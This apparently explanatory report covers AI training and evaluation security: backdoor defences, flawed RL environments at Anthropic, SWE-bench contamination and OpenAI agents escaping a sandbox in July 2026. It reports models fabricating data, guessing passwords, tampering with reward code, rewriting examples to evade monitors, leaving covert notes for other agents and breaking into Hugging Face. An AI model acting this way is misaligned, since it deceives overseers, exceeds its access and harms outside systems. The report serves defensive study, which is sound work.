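Carlini and colleagues recommended making the timing of snapshots less predictable or delaying their release. If Wikipedia captured its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors would catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither method would do much to stop subtle changes that editors don't recognise as malicious.

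A source record should include where each document came from, when the lab collected it and which filters it passed. For post-training data, it should also include the person or supplier who provided it. If a website turns out to be malicious, the lab can then find all the data it took from that site and every model trained on that data. The record also lets the lab limit how much it accepts from any one source, so an attacker with 250 documents would have to spread them over many sites instead of putting them all on a single cheap domain.

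Write access matters most for fine-tuning data, because the experiments suggest that a large dataset gives little protection against one dishonest contributor. A contractor should be able to submit new examples but not change other people's examples or edit their own after approval. Someone else should approve each batch before it enters the training set. These rules would also limit what an intruder could do with a stolen login, the scenario that the Mercor breach raised.

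Clarke and colleagues also suggest that labs combining data from several sources remove templates or tags that reveal which source an example came from, since these can act as triggers. When they took the names out of all the examples in the German experiment, the effect disappeared. They haven't tested this kind of removal as a defence in realistic training.

### Testing the trained model

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may miss the backdoor even if they try a similar phrase. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia and Llama models rarely responded to phrases that resembled the trigger. The backdoored Llama model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained on clean data.

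Some researchers try to disable backdoors without finding the trigger. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers inside a model while it runs. A pattern based on general questions, a kind that had helped detect backdoors in earlier work, did no better than random patterns. A pattern based on the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger.

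Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must choose their documents first and developers can then examine both the data and the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that examining the model will not help detect some backdoors. In those cases, the developer's advantage depends on having kept the data and a record of where it came from.

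## Flawed reinforcement learning environments at Anthropic

A badly built RL environment can teach a model to cheat even if no attacker has poisoned the data. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had discarded three days of training because of cheating. It later stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Anthropic also described an experiment in which a model trained on environments that allowed cheating went on to attack simulated computer systems to get a better score.

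### How an environment teaches a bad habit

Suppose the task in an environment is to open a company's sales website, copy last year's twelve monthly totals and save them in a spreadsheet. The website is a mock-up, and the page with the totals doesn't load. The designer wanted the grader to compare the spreadsheet with the true figures, but by mistake it checks only that the file contains twelve positive numbers. A model that reports the broken page gets 0, and one that makes up twelve numbers gets 1.

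Suppose also that the model makes up numbers in 2% of its attempts, and that the training software compares 16 attempts at a time. The chance that at least one of the 16 contains made-up numbers is

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

If all 16 attempts are honest, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing. If one contains made-up numbers, the formula for group relative policy optimization gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest attempt about −0.26. The model then makes up numbers slightly more often, so the next group is more likely to contain a cheat that the grader rewards. Longer training can't correct this, because honest attempts never get a positive advantage in this environment.

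Anthropic has found that flawed reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which models can cheat in or can complete only by cheating, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. It found cases in the training of Claude Mythos 5 where the intended solution to a task involving a simulated computer or website was unavailable, and the model fabricated data or guessed passwords. The model sometimes reasoned that this was acceptable because the website wasn't real. Anthropic found such reasoning in about 0.025% of the model's RL attempts.

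Faulty graders are common in public environments too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write incorrect bug fixes that would still pass the tests in 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. A newer model may therefore easily cheat in an environment that seemed safe with its predecessor.

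Rajan also examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train an open coding model. All had passed their tests, but their code differed from the reference fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One passed by recognising the test's exact input.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which gave a more serious reason to worry about models cheating on coding tests than the nuisance to programmers. They taught a model about several ways to cheat, through its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could check anything.

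The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding exercises. It sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' goals. This was emergent misalignment, which bad fine-tuning data can also cause.

The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from cheating, giving it more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed. The idea behind inoculation prompting is that the model learns to see the cheat as following instructions rather than breaking rules, so it is less likely to start breaking rules in other ways. The model still learns the cheat, though, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as a backup.

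Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They found that the models usually learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One small Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of trials in a test about framing a colleague, but in less than 6% of trials in each of three other tests. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help.

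The researchers suggest that their models may just have memorised the three available cheats, while a model trained with many kinds of cheat available might learn to look for cheats in general. Larger models may also respond differently. It is therefore uncertain how far Anthropic's result applies to other companies' models.

In some runs, Golechha and colleagues also added a common penalty that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Models trained with it sometimes cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, which could make cheating harder to catch.

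### The rollback and the freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released to a small group of customers. Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward that Anthropic had designed to encourage honesty.

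Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training. It changed the environments before resuming, because the model could otherwise have relearned the habits.

By spring, Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and staff could not fix problems as quickly as new ones appeared.

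Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in some runs. This reasoning is the text the model writes to work through a problem before answering, and developers often read it for signs of cheating. If the grader can read it, training may reward reasoning that merely looks good, and the model may learn to leave out its plans to cheat.

The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL attempts, according to the April risk update. The affected attempts were in office work, graphical computer interface use, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

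Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that Anthropic could have found the error with little effort. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text.) Redwood suggested looking at exactly what the grader received in 100 random attempts. If 8% of attempts were affected, the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000.

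This check would probably have missed an earlier error, which exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood's other suggestion, which is better for rare faults, is to change only the reasoning in a finished attempt, run the grader again and see whether the reward changes. A lab could do this automatically for every environment. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the problem and noted that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview didn't depend much on readable reasoning.

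In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software that ran the environments, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also introduced a specification that every environment and reward must follow, and rebuilt its review process. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before being used in another training run.

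During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. This figure is only a rough guide to how much cheating the company had been rewarding, because it includes tasks that were merely broken or misconfigured and leaves out any flaws that the review missed.

Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in these cases, and might have made things worse by giving reviewers more warnings to check. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

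Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments again in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

### Hacker-Opus

To find out what a model might become without these checks, Anthropic trained one on 80 flawed environments. All were real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and compared it with the checkpoint they had started from.

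They tested the model in simulations, in which another language model wrote the response to each of its commands, so the commands couldn't damage any real system. One simulation was a simplified version of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The task had no honest solution, and the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. To get the answer, the model had to break into simulated systems, including another company's.

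Anthropic reported on 9 September that Hacker-Opus did so in 38% of runs. There were few enough runs that the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. None of the eight production models tested did it. The starting checkpoint didn't attack anything without authorisation in the researchers' cybersecurity simulations either.

In other tests, Hacker-Opus tampered with the code that set its reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. It also gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. Its reasoning in these cases showed a strong desire for a high score.

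Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. Its behavior resembles what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and does what it believes the grader will reward.

This makes a model like Hacker-Opus hard to evaluate. It might do well on a standard set of alignment questions, and a developer could release it without seeing how it behaves when it has a difficult task and a score to earn. Evaluators therefore need to include tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic has added some to its pre-release tests.

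### Did flawed environments cause the real incidents?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed. The Hacker-Opus experiment makes this plausible. In that experiment, the attacks appeared only after the extra training. The production models had also been through a lot of reinforcement learning, but they did not carry out the Hugging Face attack in simulation.

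But the experiment used a much higher proportion of bad environments than a normal training run. Researchers had selected all 80 for their flaws, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix during the freeze. A smaller proportion could have a weaker effect, or none if the good environments taught the model not to cheat.

The simulations are also an imperfect guide to behaviour on real systems. When another model is making up the environment, the model being tested may correctly conclude that it is fake and take more risks as a result. In a different simulation, based on the real incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model believed that at least part of the situation was fake.

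Mythos 5 was responsible for the real incident that worried Anthropic most, yet it never carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack. One might have expected at least a few attacks from a milder version of Hacker-Opus. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's main failings as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that it explained away evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its models' training and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in RL and in 2.0% near the end. If the environments had consistently rewarded this reasoning, the rate should have risen. Anthropic also blames the tests, in which the models were told that they had no internet access when they did. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

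Another possible cause is that Anthropic left out of training a few environments it had built to teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and Anthropic worried that the environments made the model lazy.

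Anthropic now calls this a mistake. Its researchers later took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's RL training and continued training it with a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. This comparison is more direct evidence about Mythos 5 than the Hacker-Opus experiment, because both versions came from the same training run, but it still measures behaviour only in simulations.

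### Checking environments before a run

A specification for environments is most useful if software can enforce it. For example, it could define exactly what the grader receives, so that the training system removes the model's reasoning before any grader runs and individual authors can't expose that reasoning to the grader by mistake. The specification could also require every environment to include a reference solution that earns full reward and a few wrong ones that earn none. The spreadsheet environment would have failed this test because its grader would have accepted the wrong answers.

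Some flaws are ordinary failures of access control. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of a group of AI agents, lists several in public environments. In one environment, reference solutions were on a branch of the code repository inside the sandbox, and in another, the official fix was in the repository's history. Under least privilege, the grader would keep the answers where the sandbox cannot reach them.

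Reviewers should also try to cheat. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using AI agents to look for cheats before training, repairing the environments and then having the agents search again. One round is seldom enough, because blocking one cheat can leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found that models could cheat in 22% of 1,860 tasks, often in several ways. According to Rajan, that project's repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

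Repairs can introduce new faults. Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block the wrong fixes, and 61.9% of these tests also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then reported that seven cheatable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. A lab should therefore run the new grader on both the reference solution and the known cheats before re-certifying a repaired environment.

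### Changes, monitoring and rollback during a run

Even careful review misses problems that appear only once training pushes a model toward higher rewards. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run. Anthropic instead stopped all changes while it repaired its system. Fixing environments during a run removes a bad reward sooner, but each fix can introduce another fault and makes it harder to work out later what the model learned from which version.

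Change control can reduce this risk without permanently freezing the environment. A lab could require a second person to approve each change, and it could record the hash of the version used in every run. If the certificate applied only to that hash, an edited environment would be uncertified until someone had checked the new version.

Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of cheating. In about 90% of the examples, it detected the cheating often enough to raise a severe warning. It was less reliable when a model did only the graded part of a task, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also did not flag one cheat because an inoculation prompt had said the cheat was allowed.

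In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote examples of cheating to make them less obvious. With a single try, it couldn't get any of them below the threshold for a severe warning. After several rounds in which it could read the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below the threshold.

This is a good reason not to use the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it doesn't train against its monitors. It uses them to find faults in environments, which staff then repair. On some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* instead set the reward to zero when a grader confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked answer. This prevents training from reinforcing the cheats the grader catches, but could favour those it misses.

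The same team kept detected cheating below 2% of attempts throughout its final run. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% rate would have meant 250 cheating attempts per update. A model can therefore get plenty of practice at cheating even when the rate is low, especially if the cheating is concentrated in a few environments.

Rollback depends on noticing a habit early and keeping a checkpoint from before it began. Anthropic lost only three days in February, but it had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training, when going back would have lost far more time. Labs can make the decision easier by running a fixed set of tests for cheating on checkpoints as they save them, to learn roughly when a habit appeared. They also need to keep the matching versions of the environments to find out which one caused it.

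Someone also has to act on the warnings. The person who built an environment may be under pressure to keep it in the training run, so an independent reviewer should decide whether to dismiss a warning and should record why. The lab could regularly give a sample of dismissed warnings to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer disagrees with a dismissal, the lab can remove the environment and check whether the model has already learned to cheat in it.

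## Contaminated test answers in SWE-bench Verified

Evaluations can have the same faults as RL environments. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had broken tasks and answers left where the model could find them. It was a standard test of how well AI models repair real software until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it.

### What the benchmark measures

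Each task begins with a fault that somebody reported on GitHub and a programmer later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the fault. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. The second group already passes, and catches repairs that break something else. The model solves the task only if its repaired code passes every test.

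The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, and some of its tasks were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a better version. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each one, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI companies soon began quoting scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI tracks progress in this kind of programming under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities.

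### How the benchmark lost its value

The answers were public from the start because the programmers' fixes are on GitHub, where AI developers collect code for training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study that searched very large collections of web text, also found questions from AI benchmarks copied into blogs, papers and online quizzes.

Models seemed to have memorized the tasks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On similar tasks from other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, no model got much more than half right. The models had probably seen those projects in training too, so familiarity with popular code doesn't easily explain the gap. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test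 Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) also gave models very little context, and concluded that the tasks themselves had leaked.

Some answers were also in the test environment. In 2025, a public report on GitHub showed that the copies of the code given to models included saved versions from after the fix, so an agent could look up the answer. The benchmark's maintainers had believed that their software removed these versions. They said the flaw had affected only a small fraction of runs, and they corrected it.

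By then, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark itself. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

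| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests check work that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The programmer fixed three faults at once, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI had picked tasks that its own model found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the earlier error rate estimate of 5% to 10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

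A model could pass despite some of these faults if it had already learned what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. A human expert might have remembered this too, but the task was supposed to measure programming skill.

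On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

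In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a repaired version. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the checks, and the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The best system then solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the repaired test can barely rank the strongest models. It still accepts some wrong answers. Rajan got incorrect solutions past the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, including one that was little more than a table of the 16 queries the tests used.

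### Four routes to a misleading score

**Answers in training data.** OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of SWE-bench Verified three models had memorized, namely its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 questioned them about every task, with access to the answers and 15 turns to try different approaches. One AI judge rated how much the model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini reproduced details of one task and its fix from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit doesn't show how many tasks each model had memorized.

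**Answers left in the test environment.** Answers continued to leak through saved versions in other benchmarks and in older copies of SWE-bench. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI agent review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. In 9% of them, the model took the fix from the project's later history. The AI company Poolside, in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), says that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating through leaked history or web searches.

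**Answers found online during the test.** Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of the same attempts and copied it almost word for word. A leak can also be partial. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only which benchmark a question comes from, pages that give helpful context, and pages that contain the question with its answer. Some models have gone well beyond a web search to look for answers, as happened with ExploitGym in July 2026.

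After Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, so its score would have fallen to about 32% if it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself. The smaller drop shows that it often looked up answers to problems it could have solved.

SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its grader in the sandbox that the agent had just used, so changes the agent made there could affect the result. Dan and colleagues found a few cases in which agents that could not download a software component made a fake one. The agents' work passed in the sandbox they had used but failed in a fresh one. Models that were rewarded for cheating during training may be more likely to look for ways to influence the grader.

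*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) doesn't count a manipulated grader as contamination, because the model learns nothing about the answer. The score is just as misleading, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since hiding the answers doesn't protect the grader.

### How much contamination changes a score

The reported score is

S = (1 − c)p + cq

where c is the share of tasks that are contaminated, p is the model's true success rate and q is its success rate on contaminated tasks. The score is therefore too high by

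S − p = c(q − p)

Contamination inflates the score only if it helps the model. If a model solves contaminated and clean tasks at the same rate, q equals p and the score is correct, however many tasks have leaked.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, provide real numbers. To estimate which fixes a model had probably seen in training, they tested whether it could complete distinctive passages from a project's code. They then checked whether the fix was in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. One agent running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 384 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 122 of the 174 tasks that seemed clean, or 70.1%, and 262 of the 326 that seemed contaminated, or 80.4%. So c is 326/500, or 0.652, and

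S = 0.348 × 0.701 + 0.652 × 0.804 ≈ 0.768

The reported score of 76.8% is 6.7 percentage points above the score on clean tasks. But the formula assumes that clean and contaminated tasks are equally hard, and here the clean ones were harder. About 14% of them were rated as one to four hours' work, compared with 8% of the whole benchmark. If the clean tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, the agent's success rate on them would be about 73.9%, leaving only 2.9 points that contamination could explain.

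Wu and colleagues found that the effect of contaminated training data has shrunk. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 42.5% lower, in relative terms, on clean tasks than on the full benchmark, but by 2025 the difference had fallen to 5.2%. Looking up answers has become a bigger problem in some newer models. When Jain closed the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase.

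Contamination can also change which model looks best. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. After Cursor closed the leaks, Opus 4.6 led with 76.1% to Composer 2.5's 71.6%.

### What the same error does to a safety test

Suppose a lab tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and will release it if it refuses at least 90% of them. The model's true refusal rate is 85%, but 40% of the test requests were in its training data with the correct refusals, and it refuses all of those. The recorded score is

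0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.91

The lab releases the model, believing that it complies with 9% of dangerous requests when the real figure is 15%.

In a test of dangerous abilities, the same kind of leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a lab restricts any model that succeeds in at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A model that would succeed in 30% of them without help has seen the solutions to 40% of the tasks. It succeeds in 90% of those and 30% of the rest, for a score of 54%, so the lab restricts it unnecessarily. The inflated score could also hide a real increase in a later model's abilities.

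Broken tests can cause the more dangerous mistake of underestimating a model. If the tests for 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution, a model that can carry out 60% of the attacks will score 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The lab might then release the model without the restrictions it needs. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

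### Test data that runs code

A benchmark can also be used to attack the people who run it. Some datasets come as pickle files, the Python format that can make a model checkpoint run commands when loaded. CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images for testing classifiers, has a version in this format. A malicious copy could run commands on the tester's machine before the test begins.

Other datasets have come with a script that downloads and prepares the data. Hugging Face's "datasets" library used to run these scripts automatically when a user loaded a dataset. It later required the user's permission, and version 4.0 dropped support for the scripts in July 2025. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware and suspicious pickle instructions. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, stopped loading pickled objects by default in 2019.

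Formats that store only data, such as JSON and Parquet, are much safer, although the software that reads them can have flaws too. In 2023, the developers of PyArrow, a common tool for reading Parquet files, fixed a flaw that let a malicious file run code.

Code on an evaluation machine could copy private test questions, steal the keys that give access to a model, or change the recorded scores. A safer file format can't remove this risk for programming benchmarks, because their tasks include software and tests that have to run. Testers should therefore pin each dataset by its hash, and should load new datasets and run their tasks in a sandbox without credentials or access to other results.

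### Protecting the questions and answers

A canary string is a unique series of random characters that a benchmark's makers put in each of their files. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers do the search, and people who quote a question in a blog post may leave the string out. A canary string also wouldn't have kept the answers to SWE-bench Verified out of training data, because the fixes are in the projects' public code, which has no canary.

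OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test data. Encryption keeps ordinary web crawlers from collecting readable answers, but testers can still decrypt them. It adds little work, but the password has to stay out of the sandbox. If the makers publish the password beside the file, an agent with internet access may be able to decrypt the answers as easily as a researcher can. Encryption can't protect answers that are already public elsewhere.

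Fresh questions help because a model can't have memorised a fix that nobody had written when its training ended. Projects such as SWE-rebench therefore keep collecting new faults from GitHub. However, this collecting never ends, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. New questions can also have the same flaws as old ones. Badertdinov (2026), in *SWE-rebench*, calls fresh tasks "only the beginning" and says that a reliable test also needs fair grading and no access to existing solutions.

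Testers can block that access by removing the later history and cutting off the internet. Epoch AI does both when it runs SWE-bench Verified, which it now labels "Flawed". It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because their tests need a network connection. Partial blocks are harder to get right, and Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that blocking only GitHub proved difficult. Isolation makes a test less realistic, since programmers normally use the web and read a project's history. Telling the model not to look for answers is no substitute, because the test would then rely on the model being tested to obey.

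### Protecting the grader and checking the run

The safest arrangement is to grade the agent's work outside its sandbox, as the training software in *Sandman* does and SWE-Bench Pro V2 now does. This takes extra computing time, and small differences between the sandbox and the grading environment can make good work fail. In 13 attempts, the grader crashed because the agent had built part of the project with a different version of a tool.

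A clean grader still accepts a fake component if the agent includes it in the code it submits, so Dan and colleagues check the submitted changes separately. A clean grader also can't make up for weak tests, as Rajan's table of 16 queries showed.

Transcript review means reading the record of what an agent did during a test as well as checking its result. Cursor's reviewing agent did not know whether an attempt had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. Poolside had both an AI judge and people check its runs, and found no significant cheating after it had removed the leaked histories. Reviewing hundreds of long transcripts is expensive, and AI judges make mistakes. A transcript can show that a model opened a web page with the answer, but may not show that it remembered the answer from training. Transcripts also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

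Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers can't guarantee that every later test will be free of such leaks, since some testers may not block internet access. They recommend publishing each score with a record of the checks for that run. The study's reviewers looked at 41 documents, including benchmark papers and reports from AI organisations, and found none that covered all five types of contamination in the study's classification. The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so this is only a rough picture of current practice.

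### Private tests and outside checks

Keeping the whole test private strongly protects against memorised answers. Cursor uses its own private benchmark, and OpenAI has asked the industry to write more of them. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, professionals wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade them. Writing and grading tasks this way costs far more than collecting old faults from GitHub, and a model may still have seen the answers elsewhere. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports, where a model could know the answers from the reports without having seen the questions.

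The strongest objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. The public could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because anyone could inspect and rerun its tasks. A private test might have just as many faults, and a company that tests its own model with its own questions has an interest in a good result. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

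A private test can meet much of that standard if its owner lets an independent auditor see the questions and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The owner can publish old questions after replacing them, so that others can judge their quality. If the owner publishes a hash of the current questions before a test, the auditor can later confirm that the owner didn't change them after seeing the scores. The auditor would still have to work through the tasks, as OpenAI's engineers did, to check whether the tests accept correct answers.

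## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote with Redwood Research. Both reports were published on 26 August.

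### The environment as designed

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model receives a program with a specified weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. A successful attack lets the model read a "flag", a secret string that it submits as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container with no direct internet connection, and the agents were supposed to work alone. Many tasks need extra software, so the containers could install packages from OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Artifactory downloaded packages from public registries and kept copies, which is normally a sensible precaution.

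But Artifactory needed internet access to fetch packages, so every container that used it could reach a machine with internet access. Many containers also used the same Artifactory credential, and the service did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI used Artifactory for both training and testing.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents also ran without the usual system prompts (standing instructions) and without a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning during many of its training runs, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. Turning off the classifiers is reasonable in such a test, since a refusal would hide what a model can do, but it leaves containment almost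 entirely dependent on the sandbox.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

### Warnings from May to early July

The events behind the incident began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It could not open them without internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to get the documents through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there.

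On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began to write their own. The agents could use Artifactory as a message board without breaking into anything, because the shared credential already let them store files there.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access, but the training continued. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of another training run to 11 June, for a "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left. His timeline is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

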